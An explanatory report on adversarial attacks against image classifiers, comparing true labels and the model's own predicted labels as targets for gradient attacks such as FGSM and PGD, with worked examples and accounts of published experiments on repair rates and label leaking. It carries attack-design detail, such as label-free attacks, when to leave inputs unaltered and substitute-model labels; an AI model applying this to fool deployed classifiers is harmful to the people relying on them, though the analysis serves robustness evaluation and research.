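# True labels and predicted labels as targets in adversarial attacks

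## How a gradient attack uses a label

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The change can be too slight for a person to see, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Many of the standard methods for making one use calculus to work out how to change each pixel so that the classifier's output moves away from some label. The attacker therefore has to choose a label first, and will normally choose the true one if they know what the image shows. If they don't know, they can use the classifier's own prediction and hope that it is right.

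### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of pixel values, and returns one of m labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual notation. The network first computes a raw score for each class. These scores z₁, …, zₘ are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)),

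which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The prediction C(x) is the class with the highest probability. The correct label has its own symbol, C\*(x), and no part of the network computes it. It comes from outside, typically from a person who looked at the picture.

A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model's output for an image x fits a label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to y. This loss is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Computing this gradient requires a label y, and different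 labels generally give different gradients.

The attacker also has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to the clean input. Usually ε limits each pixel separately, so the attack may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Some researchers instead limit the number of altered pixels or the overall Euclidean distance. All of these measures approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly.

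### One step or many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, **y**)).

The label enters the formula only at the bold **y**. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by the full ε. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise it more.

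Changes this small cause so many errors because their effects add up. If a linear unit takes n pixels as input and its weights have average magnitude w, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's output by εwn. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and drove a shallow softmax classifier to a 99.9% error rate. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

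Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, **y**)) ).

Here α is a step size, normally smaller than ε, and Π is the projection. With a per-pixel budget, Π clips any pixel more than ε from its clean value back to the limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the clean input. PGD computes a new gradient at each point xₜ but uses the same label throughout. Mądry and colleagues also start the attack from random points inside the budget. They ran 100,000 such starts for each of five images from two datasets, and the final losses for a given image and network were similar. This is their main reason for trusting PGD to find nearly the worst change that any gradient-based attack could find.

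*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used a method closely related to PGD that starts from the clean image. The attack moved each pixel by 1 per step on the usual 0–255 scale and took 20 steps for a budget of 16.

### Leaving a label or reaching one

Both updates above are untargeted. They carry a plus sign, they raise the loss for y, and they do not care which class the image ends up in. A targeted attack picks a destination t and lowers the loss for it:

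x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), a recent paper on defences, makes the same distinction. It minimises the loss for the chosen label in a targeted attack and maximises the loss for the true label in an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner consider the untargeted attack weaker. In their view, it takes less computation but is often less accurate than running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the successful example closest to the original input.

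A targeted attack barely needs the true label, since its target can be any class that is unlikely to be the true one. Kurakin and colleagues used the class that the model rated least probable. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared it with an untargeted attack on the true label that had the same budget of 16 and the same number of steps. An ordinarily trained network still classified 25.9% of images correctly after the untargeted attack, but only 0.7% after the attack towards the least likely class.

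An untargeted attack can use either of two labels as y. The oracle target is the true label, C\*(x). The pseudo-label target is C(x), the class to which the model gives the highest probability on the clean input. The attacker computes C(x) once and uses it for every later step. The two targets differ exactly when the model misclassifies the clean input.

Anyone who runs a standard attack library may be using the pseudo-label target without having chosen it. CleverHans, an open-source attack library, has a routine that uses the model's top prediction when the user supplies no label, and treats that prediction as a constant when it computes gradients. The fast gradient attack in another library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, also uses the model's predictions unless the user passes in the true labels. The toolbox's documentation gives the reason as label leaking, in which a perturbation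 built from the true label can carry information about that label. This is a concern about evaluation, unrelated to whether an attacker knows the true labels.

### A wrong prediction and a changed prediction

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a toy classifier computes logits of 4a for cat, 3b for dog and a constant 0.5 for fox. On the clean input, where a = b = 0.5, the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The model predicts cat, but the picture shows a dog.

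This example uses FGSM with the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.1. With the oracle target, y is dog and the gradient is (2.19, −2.01), so the attack raises a to 0.6 and lowers b to 0.4. With the pseudo-label target, y is cat and the gradient is (−1.81, 0.99), so both pixels move the other way.

| | Label to leave | Pixels (a, b) | Prediction | Wrong? | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | none | (0.5, 0.5) | cat, 0.55 | yes | n/a |
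| Oracle target | dog | (0.6, 0.4) | cat, 0.69 | yes | no |
| Pseudo-label target | cat | (0.4, 0.6) | dog, 0.48 | no | yes |

The oracle attack makes the model more confident in its wrong prediction, cat, without changing it. The pseudo-label attack changes the prediction to dog, which is correct. This report calls such an accidental correction a repair. If the picture had shown a cat, the two attacks would have been identical, and both would have changed the correct prediction to dog, which would have been wrong. If it had shown a fox, the pseudo-label attack would still have changed the prediction to dog, which would also have been wrong.

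The same example shows why the attacker reads the predicted label only once. At (0.4, 0.6) the model predicts dog. If the attacker read the prediction again at this point, the attack would start pushing away from dog, and its next step of 0.1 would return it to the clean input.

"The attack succeeded" can mean that the final prediction is wrong, C(x′) ≠ C\*(x), or that it has changed, C(x′) ≠ C(x). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists both among the common definitions, calling the first "corrupted instance" and the second "prediction change", and notes that authors often don't state which they use. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that a changed prediction may or may not be correct.

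A stricter criterion, C(x′) ≠ C\*(x′), compares the prediction with the true label of the altered image. It matters when the alteration could change what the image shows. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers are assumed to know, defines adversarial examples this way. The criterion is hard to apply in practice because usually nobody has labelled x′.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, worked out when the definitions agree. A changed prediction guarantees a misclassified x′ if the model was right on the clean input and the change was too small to alter the true label. If the model may have been wrong on the clean input, a changed prediction no longer guarantees a misclassification. Their test case is far from photographs but makes the gap easy to compute. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label and the model's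 prediction each depend on whether a particular set of bits are all 1. If the model's rule uses 100 bits and the true rule uses 10, an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the prediction, but at most 11 on average to reach an input that the model gets wrong, so the model looks more than four times as robust under the first definition.

Papers still conflate the criteria. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes an adversarial example as one that leads to an incorrect prediction, but gives the formal condition as a changed prediction. *VTarbel* (2025) uses "original label" for the model's own output on the clean input, though a reader might well take it to mean the true label.

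This usually does no harm, because of how researchers choose their test inputs. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks that work without access to a model's internals and found that the evaluations implicitly start from images the model classifies correctly. On those images C(x) and C\*(x) are the same label, so both targets produce the same attack and both criteria count the same successes. Without that filter, the wrong-prediction criterion also counts images the model already misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack on a classifier that is right 80% of the time needs to change nothing in 20% of cases. Applying the filter, however, requires knowing the true labels.

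### Who holds the true label

On a benchmark, the evaluator has the true labels. For example, the ImageNet validation set that Kurakin and colleagues used has 50,000 labeled images. The evaluator can use the labels to set the class that the attack pushes away from, to score the result, or both. One such score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

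A real attacker may have no labels. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) distinguishes two ways an altered digital input can reach a classifier. In the first, the attacker picks an image from a private stock of labelled images, alters it and submits it, and so knows the true label. In the second, the attacker is a man in the middle who intercepts an image that an honest party has sent for classification, alters it and passes it on. Nobody has labelled this image, and the honest party may have sent it to find out what it shows.

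An interceptor who knows the classifier's decision rule can still guarantee that the prediction changes, but not that the new prediction is wrong. Miller and colleagues note that the change might correct a wrong decision, and they expect such failures to be fairly common where the classifier often confuses some of its classes. They reach this conclusion by reasoning and do not measure it. How much using the pseudo-label weakens an attack depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with.

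They also write that all work on such attacks assumes a known true label. This seems about right for the stated threat models but is too strong for practice. Three years earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had recommended that evaluators replace the true label with the model's most likely one, though their reason was label leaking, not an interceptor.

Ordinary encryption between sender and classifier would defeat a man-in-the-middle attack, as Miller and colleagues note. An attacker who does intercept an image can usually tell its true label by looking at it, as with a stop sign. The true label is out of reach when images arrive too fast for anyone to inspect, or when reading them takes expertise the attacker lacks, as with a medical scan. To simulate that attacker on a benchmark, an evaluator has to withhold the labels while the attack runs and use them only for scoring.

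## What the predicted label costs the attacker

The two targets differ only on inputs that the model already misclassifies, so using the pseudo-label can weaken the attack only on those inputs. The pseudo-label attack may correct these errors, which the oracle attack normally leaves in place.

### Accuracy after each attack

Three rates determine the size of the loss. Clean accuracy, a, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The flip rate, s, is the share of those correct predictions that the attack turns into wrong ones. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong predictions that the pseudo-label attack turns into correct ones. The model's accuracy after each attack is then:

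- oracle target: a(1 − s)
- pseudo-label target: a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The term a(1 − s) is the fraction of all predictions that are correct before the attack and stay correct after it, and it is the same for both attacks. The extra term, (1 − a)r, is how much higher the model's accuracy is after the attack when the attacker doesn't know the true label. It is the model's error rate multiplied by the repair rate, so it cannot exceed the error rate.

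Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and both attacks flip 90% of those predictions, leaving 80 correct. The oracle attack corrects none of the model's 200 errors, so accuracy falls to 8%. The pseudo-label attack corrects 30% of them, or 60, so accuracy falls only to 14%. The next table keeps s = 0.90 and r = 0.30 and varies the model's accuracy before the attack.

| Clean accuracy | After oracle attack | After pseudo-label attack | Cost to the attacker |
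|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 11% | 1.5 points |
| 80% | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 20% | 2% | 26% | 24 points |

Against the weakest model, the pseudo-label attack raises accuracy from 20% to 26%. The attack lowers accuracy only if a·s > (1 − a)·r, where a is the clean accuracy, s is the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong, and r is the share of wrong predictions that it corrects. At the values of s and r here, that requires a clean accuracy above 25%. Miller and colleagues expected accidental corrections to be fairly common where a classifier makes many errors, which is consistent with the formula if r is not small.

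The oracle formula assumes that an oracle attack never corrects one of the model's errors. A large step could correct one by accident if the loss surface curves sharply, and label leaking can also correct errors. An attacker who has the true label can prevent both by submitting the clean image whenever the model already misclassifies it.

### How often an attack repairs an error

The repair rate is the share of wrong predictions that the attack changes, multiplied by the share of those changed predictions that move to the true class. With two classes, the second factor is 1 because any change to a wrong prediction makes it correct. With more classes, it can be lower because a prediction can move from one wrong class to another.

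Some defences use an attack to correct a misclassification. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes attacking an adversarial example a second time, pushing it away from the class the model now predicts until the prediction changes. The method works best when the model's region for the wrong class shares enough of a border with its region for the correct class. A pseudo-label attacker runs the same procedure on a misclassified image, but is trying to cause an error rather than correct one.

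*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a second attack can undo the first. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on attacked images. It classified 8,492 of the 10,000 test images correctly. A PGD attack on those images produced 2,908 wrong predictions and left 5,584 correct. A second attack then pushed each altered image away from the label the model predicted for it. Of the 2,908 wrong predictions, 2,889 changed and 1,928 became correct, a repair rate of 66%. Of the 5,584 correct predictions, only 2,551 changed, a flip rate of 46%.

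Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training, which stabilises the model's output for the true class but not for the wrong classes, so wrong predictions are easier to change. A pseudo-label attacker therefore gets a low s and a high r against such a model, both of which weaken the attack. The second attack lowered accuracy on the 8,492 images only from 66% to 58%. If it had left the wrong predictions alone, accuracy would have dropped to 36%.

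However, PGD had just created these errors by pushing each image out of the correct region, so the way back was short. A photograph that the model gets wrong without any attack might lie much further from the correct class. The experiment doesn't establish that the model's 1,508 natural errors are as easy to repair. If they were, using the pseudo-label would leave accuracy on the full test set at about 66% instead of 56%.

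Small changes do correct some natural errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives examples of images that a classifier got wrong with high confidence but classified correctly after a slight alteration. The paper attributes this to sound evidence for the right class that was already in the image, so the alteration only had to disrupt the misleading features. Because these examples were selected, they show that r is above zero on natural errors, but not how far above.

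### When to leave an input alone

So far the attacker has altered every image. A man-in-the-middle attacker can also pass an image on unchanged, which may do more damage than altering it when the prediction is doubtful.

Suppose the model's prediction for an image is correct with probability p. Attacking the image creates an error with probability p·s and removes one with probability (1 − p)·r. On average, attacking pays only if

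p·s > (1 − p)·r, or equivalently p > r / (r + s).

At s = 0.90 and r = 0.30, the threshold is 0.25, and an attacker would rarely find a prediction uncertain enough to leave alone. A robust model lowers s, which raises the threshold. At s = 0.50 and r = 0.60, the threshold is about 0.55.

If the model is right on 90% of one group of 800 images and on 40% of another 200, its clean accuracy is again 80%. At those second rates, attacking all 1,000 images leaves 520 correct predictions. Attacking only the first group leaves 488, because attacking the second would raise its correct predictions from 80 to 112. An oracle attack would leave 400, so skipping the second group closes about a quarter of the 120-prediction gap caused by the missing labels.

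The attacker can't observe p directly. The obvious estimate is the model's confidence, which is the highest probability in its output. This works if the model is calibrated, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, but many models aren't. Suppose, at the same rates, that an overconfident model has 70% confidence on each image in a batch but is right on only 45% of them. Because 70% is well above the threshold, the attacker goes ahead, and for every 100 images the attack creates about 22 errors and corrects 33. If an underconfident model instead has 50% confidence and is right 75% of the time, the attacker doesn't attack and misses a net gain of about 22 errors per 100 images.

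*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that models with under- or over-confident predictions on average are harder to attack with standard methods. This is awkward for the rule, because a low flip rate raises the threshold and makes the decision to abstain matter more, in the models whose confidence is the least reliable guide. An attacker could use labelled images of the same kind to correct the confidence figures and to estimate s and r, but couldn't check these against the images under attack without their true labels.

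An attacker with full access to the model need not rely on average rates, because they can run the attack privately and see which class, j, the model assigns to the altered image. Submitting that image changes the prediction from C(x) to j, which raises the chance of a misclassification if C(x) is more likely than j to be the true label. This is always so under the model's own probabilities for the unaltered image, because C(x) is by definition the class with the highest one. An attacker who trusted those probabilities would therefore always submit the altered image. Withholding it makes sense only if the attacker has evidence that the probabilities leave out, such as a known tendency of the model to mistake one class for another.

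If a prediction is easy to flip, that is evidence that it was wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wu and colleagues, 66% of the predictions were right before the second attack. Among the 5,440 that the attack changed, only 47% had been right, and 35% of the replacements were right. The changes therefore lowered accuracy on those predictions by 12 points, much less than one would expect from the 66%. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* similarly concludes from natural errors that a model may have been overconfident if a tiny change overturns its confident prediction.

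### Why the label has to stay fixed

As the two-pixel example showed, an attacker who rereads the prediction after a flip starts to undo the flip. Over many steps, the result depends on when the attack happens to stop.

Suppose a model's logit for cat exceeds its logit for dog by 1.0, and each step away from cat reduces this lead by 0.4. After three steps the lead is −0.2, so the model predicts dog. If the attack keeps cat as the label, the fourth step takes the lead to −0.6, and later steps lower it further until the budget runs out. If the attack instead uses the model's current prediction as the label at each step, the fourth step moves away from dog and returns the lead to 0.2. The lead then alternates between −0.2 and 0.2, so a 20-step attack ends with the model predicting cat, as it did at the start, while a 21-step attack ends with it predicting dog.

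*Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) builds a defence on the same reversal. If an attack has moved an input from class A into class B, a second untargeted attack that uses B as its label will probably move it back to A. The defender doesn't know whether an image has been attacked, but can expect its true label to be one of the two classes. An attacker who keeps updating the label to the model's current prediction carries out this second attack on their own adversarial example.

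Stopping at the first changed prediction would also avoid the reversal, but it would leave the image close to the boundary, whereas further steps with the original label fixed can move it farther away. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding random noise to adversarial examples before classifying them. On the TRADES model, the noise raised accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.0% under PGD, which keeps taking steps after it succeeds. It raised accuracy from 59.5% to 67.8% under Square, which stops once it succeeds, and from 53.6% to 69.3% under FAB, which searches for the smallest change that works.

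The attacker should also compute the predicted label C(x) before applying any random start, because the prediction for a borderline image may be different at the starting point.

### Labels from a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the victim model, or who doesn't trust its accuracy, can get the pseudo-label from a substitute model instead. Both models can mislabel images, and not necessarily the same ones.

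The next table gives an example where the victim classifies 80% of inputs correctly and the substitute 90%. The attacker takes only the label from the substitute and computes gradients on the victim. As before, s = 0.90 and r = 0.30. The example also assumes that a wrong label still flips 20% of the victim's correct predictions, and that the two models make the same error when both are wrong.

| Victim | Substitute's label | Share of inputs | What the attack does | Correct afterwards |
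|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | flips 90% | 7.6% |
| right | wrong | 4% | flips 20% | 3.2% |
| wrong | right | 14% | keeps the error | 0% |
| wrong | wrong | 6% | repairs 30% | 1.8% |

Using the substitute's labels as targets leaves the victim with 12.6% accuracy after the attack, compared with 14% for the victim's own labels and 8% for the true ones. The substitute's labels help on the 14% of inputs where the substitute is right and the victim is wrong. They hurt on the 4% where the reverse is true, because the attack then pushes the input away from a class the victim did not predict. If a substitute were no more accurate than the victim and made different errors, its labels could easily be worse targets than the victim's own.

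In practice the substitute often supplies the gradients as well. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), which attacks classifiers of items in a network of links, trains a substitute and uses its predictions in place of the labels the attacker lacks. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) uses FGSM with predicted labels to attack classifiers of electrical recordings from the brain. On one task, labels and gradients from the victim cut its accuracy from 82% to 19%. When they came from a substitute instead, accuracy fell to 23% if the substitute had the same architecture as the victim, but only to 68% if it had a different one. These figures combine the effects of wrong labels and of gradients that transfer poorly, and no run in the experiment separates the two.

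### Why benchmarks hide the cost

If an evaluator keeps only the images that the model classifies correctly, then a = 1 and the term (1 − a)r is zero, whatever the repair rate r. This filter is the usual practice, as the previous section noted. *VoteAlign* (2026), for example, covers the detection of attacks against CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. It starts from images that CLIP classifies correctly and computes detection rates only on those that the attack then turns into errors. This suits a paper on detection, since a detector is meant to catch successful attacks, but such a test measures only s and gives no information about r.

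*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 public contest that came closer to the situation of an attacker without labels. The untargeted track gave each attack program unlabelled images, and the organisers scored the results against the true labels. The final round had 91 untargeted entries and 5,000 secret images. But the organisers had labelled the images with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. Images that this classifier got wrong were presumably left out of the dataset, so an entrant with a similar classifier could recover nearly all of the true labels.

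Sangxia Huang, who came second, used a substitute this way. He reasoned that an attacker typically doesn't have the true label, so his program took its label from a separate classifier and attacked several other models together. He tested it on 18,000 ImageNet images that a standard network, Inception V3, classified correctly. It fooled Inception V3 on 97% of them and the most resistant held-out model on 58%. Inception V3 is widely available and would have supplied the true label for every one of those images, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when the label is wrong.

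An evaluator doesn't need a new attack to measure how much the attacker loses by using predicted labels. They can run the existing attack on the whole test set without giving it the true labels, then use those labels to report s on the correct predictions and r on the wrong ones.

### What the measurements show

Few experiments directly compare the two targets at test time. A controlled comparison would use both on the same unfiltered inputs, with the same model, loss, budget and optimiser. None of the experiments below does this, though several allow partial conclusions.

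The EEG study is the most informative because its attack covered the whole test set, including examples the networks had misclassified. One of its tasks has two classes and concerns error-related negativity, a brain response to feedback that something has gone wrong. On people absent from the training data, the attack reduced the accuracy of a network called ShallowCNN from 67.54% to 32.46%, and that of a second network, DeepCNN, from 67.19% to 32.81%. In both cases the accuracy after the attack equals the clean error rate to two decimal places, which is what the formula gives if s and r are both 1. The attack seems to have reversed every prediction, which made the wrong ones correct.

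*On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* concludes that the attack remains effective even when the predicted labels differ considerably from the true ones. Accuracy did fall below chance, so the conclusion is fair, but an attack that used the true labels and flipped the same correct predictions would have reduced accuracy to zero. On this task, using predicted labels left accuracy about 32 percentage points higher than that, the largest gap possible for models with that error rate. The study did not include the true-label attack, so this comparison is based on arithmetic.

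Its four-class task, in which people imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, gave milder results. Again on people absent from training, the three networks' accuracy fell from 45–47% to 24–26%. Even if every correct answer after the attack was a repair, the repair rate was at most 43% to 50%. With three other classes available, at least half of the errors remained.

Two other studies compare an attack that uses the true label with one that uses no label. Wu and colleagues moved images towards the point where the model gives every class the same probability. An ordinarily trained network kept 21% accuracy under this attack and 0% under PGD with the true label, while the TRADES model kept 80% and 56%. These gaps don't measure the effect of replacing the true label with the predicted one, because the attack's goal changed too. The TRADES model misclassifies 15% of clean images, so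 by the formula, PGD with the predicted label could have left it with at most 71% accuracy, even if the attack had corrected every error. At least 9 points of the 24-point gap must therefore come from the different goal. By the same reasoning, the different goal accounts for at least 16 of the ordinary network's 21 points.

*ATAC* (2025) reports a similar contrast for undefended CLIP, using 4,000 test images from each of six datasets. PGD with the true label left an average accuracy of 0.03%. A version that ignored labels and pushed the model's internal representation of each image as far as possible from the original left 10.04%. Accuracy under the label-free attack ranged from 0.6% on aircraft photographs to 25% on STL-10, a ten-class set of everyday objects and animals. CLIP misclassifies about 4% of clean STL-10 images and about 80% of clean aircraft images. If the gap between the attacks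 had come from the label-free attack accidentally correcting misclassified images, it should have been larger on the aircraft.

The same experiment suggests that targeted attacks can avoid this problem. A targeted attack that pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class reduced CLIP's average accuracy on these datasets from about 61% to 0.21%. When a targeted attack succeeds, the prediction is correct only if the target class happens to be the true label. An attacker without labels can make that unlikely by targeting the class that the model rates least probable, as Kurakin and colleagues did. However, hitting the target class is difficult. In the 2017 contest, where entrants did not know which models they would face, the best targeted entry hit its assigned class about 40% of the time, while the best untargeted entry caused an error about 78% of the time.

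Researchers have compared true and predicted labels more directly in attacks that corrupt a model's training data, though the formula no longer applies there because the model is retrained after the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) altered 5% of the links in three networks of documents or blogs and then trained classifiers on the result. For one standard type of classifier, predicted labels led to a higher error rate than true labels on the first network (24.5% against 21.0%) and a lower one on the third (22.5% against 25.6%), with no clear difference on the second (34.6% against 34.2%). *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), which corrupted training labels instead of links, found that attacks using estimated labels did slightly worse on two regression tasks and almost the same on two classification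 tasks. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that defenders who generate adversarial examples for training have also found little difference.

In a different setting, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that the effect they were studying persisted without labels but was weaker.

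## When the true label gives the attack away

An attack that uses the predicted label is less effective on images the model already misclassifies. If the attack uses the true label instead, a model or a defence can sometimes recover that label from the perturbation. In 2016 and again in 2025, the sign of this was higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones.

### Label leaking in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier, Inception V3, robust through adversarial training. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with attacked versions, using random budgets of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. When they used FGSM with the true label for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8. A second network, which they trained and tested with single steps towards the least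 likely class, was less accurate on attacked images (73.4%) than on clean ones (77.3%), as one would expect.

If an attack raises accuracy by 12 points, it must have corrected the predictions for at least 12 of every 100 images. That is more than half of the 23 that the first network got wrong on clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and defined it per image. A label has leaked if the model classifies the image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after a corresponding attack that didn't. Counting leaks therefore takes two attacks per image, and labels can leak without overall accuracy rising. When the team revisited the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the paper that introduced FGSM, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at the perturbation budget where leaking was worst. Nobody had noticed because the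 attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell.

Their explanation is that a single step along the gradient is such a simple and predictable change that a network can learn to recognise it. A linear classifier shows how this could work. If the logits are zₖ = wₖ · x, where wₖ is the list of weights for class k, then the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL(x, y) = (p₁w₁ + … + pₘwₘ) − w_y.

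The part in brackets is the same for every label. The last term is the weight list of the chosen label, so each label leaves its own pattern on the image. FGSM applies this pattern at full strength even where the gradient is tiny. A network trained on many such images with their true labels can learn that the pattern that lowers the score for dog usually appears on pictures of dogs. In a deep network the gradient varies more from one image to the next, but a single step still allows little variety.

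Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. It also vanished when they built the perturbation without the true label. This is to be expected, because an x′ computed from only x and the model can't contain any information about the true label that x lacked. A given classifier might still do better on x′ if the change happens to correct an error. But an attacker who also uses the true label can add information about it that wasn't in x.

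### Attacks that avoid the true label

The simplest way to keep the true label out of FGSM is to use the predicted label instead. Kurakin and colleagues also tried single steps towards the least likely class and towards a random class. Another method raised the entropy of the model's output, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ), which makes the model less certain without targeting any label. They used random noise as a control.

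They trained a separate network on each kind of example for 90,000 steps. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean images and on images attacked by FGSM using the true label.

| Examples used in training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
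| Entropy step | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Noise of random sign | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

Label leaking inflates the results in the second row. Of the other methods, training on examples that target a random class or the least likely class worked best, while training on predicted-label examples made the model barely more robust than no adversarial training. Yet the same paper recommends replacing the true label with the predicted one.

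Both can be true because the recommendation is about testing. An evaluator needs a perturbation that adds no information about the right answer, and an attack using the predicted label produces one. Someone training a network needs examples that make it more robust, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend targeting a random class or the least likely class for this. The table also doesn't show how well the network trained on predicted-label examples resists a predicted-label attack, because the test used the true label.

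The appendix that reports this result doesn't explain why those examples helped so little. The result is odd because the predicted-label and true-label examples are identical whenever the network classifies a training image correctly. On a misclassified image, the predicted-label step pushes the image away from a wrong class and may make it easier to classify. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, many of the attacks may have been no harder than clean images. But the network would have classified most images correctly by the end, so this probably can't explain the whole 36-point gap between the predicted-label and random-class rows at a budget of 8.

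### Disputes about the cause and the remedy

The 2016 explanation implies that a network has to train on true-label examples before it can exploit them. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) found a counterexample in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, building the attacked images only with single steps towards the least likely class. It correctly classified 92.3% of test images when they were clean and 95.2% after true-label FGSM with a budget of 16. The table above shows a weaker version of this effect in the network trained on random-class steps, whose accuracy rose from 73.0% at a budget of 2 to 76.5% at a budget of 8, slightly above its clean accuracy.

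Na and colleagues propose a geometric cause. FGSM moves in a straight line, so a longer step does more damage only if the gradient further along still points in roughly the same direction as at the clean image. In smaller, 20-layer networks, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean and attacked images. After adversarial training, this correlation fell quickly as the budget grew and was slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. Where it is negative, going further in the original direction tends to lower the loss again. On this account, a long step overshoots the damaging region, so the attack can weaken without the network recognising any pattern.

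The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The negative correlations were small when averaged over 128 images, and they appeared at much lower budgets than the 16 at which accuracy exceeded its clean level. For accuracy to exceed that level, the loss on some misclassified images also has to fall below its starting value, not just below its peak. Because the test attack used the true label, the result is evidence against the proposed cause of leaking, but not against the advice to keep the true label out of the test. Under either explanation, the 95.2% accuracy does not show that the network was robust, since a multi-step attack with the true label and a budget of only 4 cut its accuracy to 9.2%.

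Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, objected to the remedy instead. They argued that training should use strong attacks, and that true-label FGSM was stronger than steps towards the least likely class or a random one. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using attacks generated from copies of the network saved after each pass through the training data. FGSM did more damage than the other two attacks, both to an ordinarily trained network and to networks trained on examples from each of the three attacks.

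An adversarially trained network often produces weak FGSM examples against itself, but Vivek and colleagues found that copies saved early in training produced much more damaging ones. This is consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' earlier warning about testing a network on its own FGSM examples. The ranking of the attacks also seems to depend on the task. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Kurakin and colleagues found that single steps towards the least likely class left 27% to 31% of images correctly classified, while FGSM left 31% to 37% over a similar range of budgets.

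Vivek and colleagues also use "label leaking" in a different sense, to mean that accuracy is higher at large budgets than at small ones. By that definition the network from Na and colleagues leaks too, since its accuracy under FGSM rose from 86.0% at a budget of 2 to 95.2% at 16. Vivek and colleagues didn't include the predicted label in their comparison, but it would have given an equally strong attack on any image that the attacked copy classifies correctly.

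### A defence that does better under attack

Label leaking reappeared with defences for CLIP. The previous section mentioned *ATAC*'s attacks on undefended CLIP, but the paper mainly presents a defence of the same name. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the class whose text description has the most similar embedding. The defence corrects the image's embedding before CLIP picks a class, without changing CLIP's weights.

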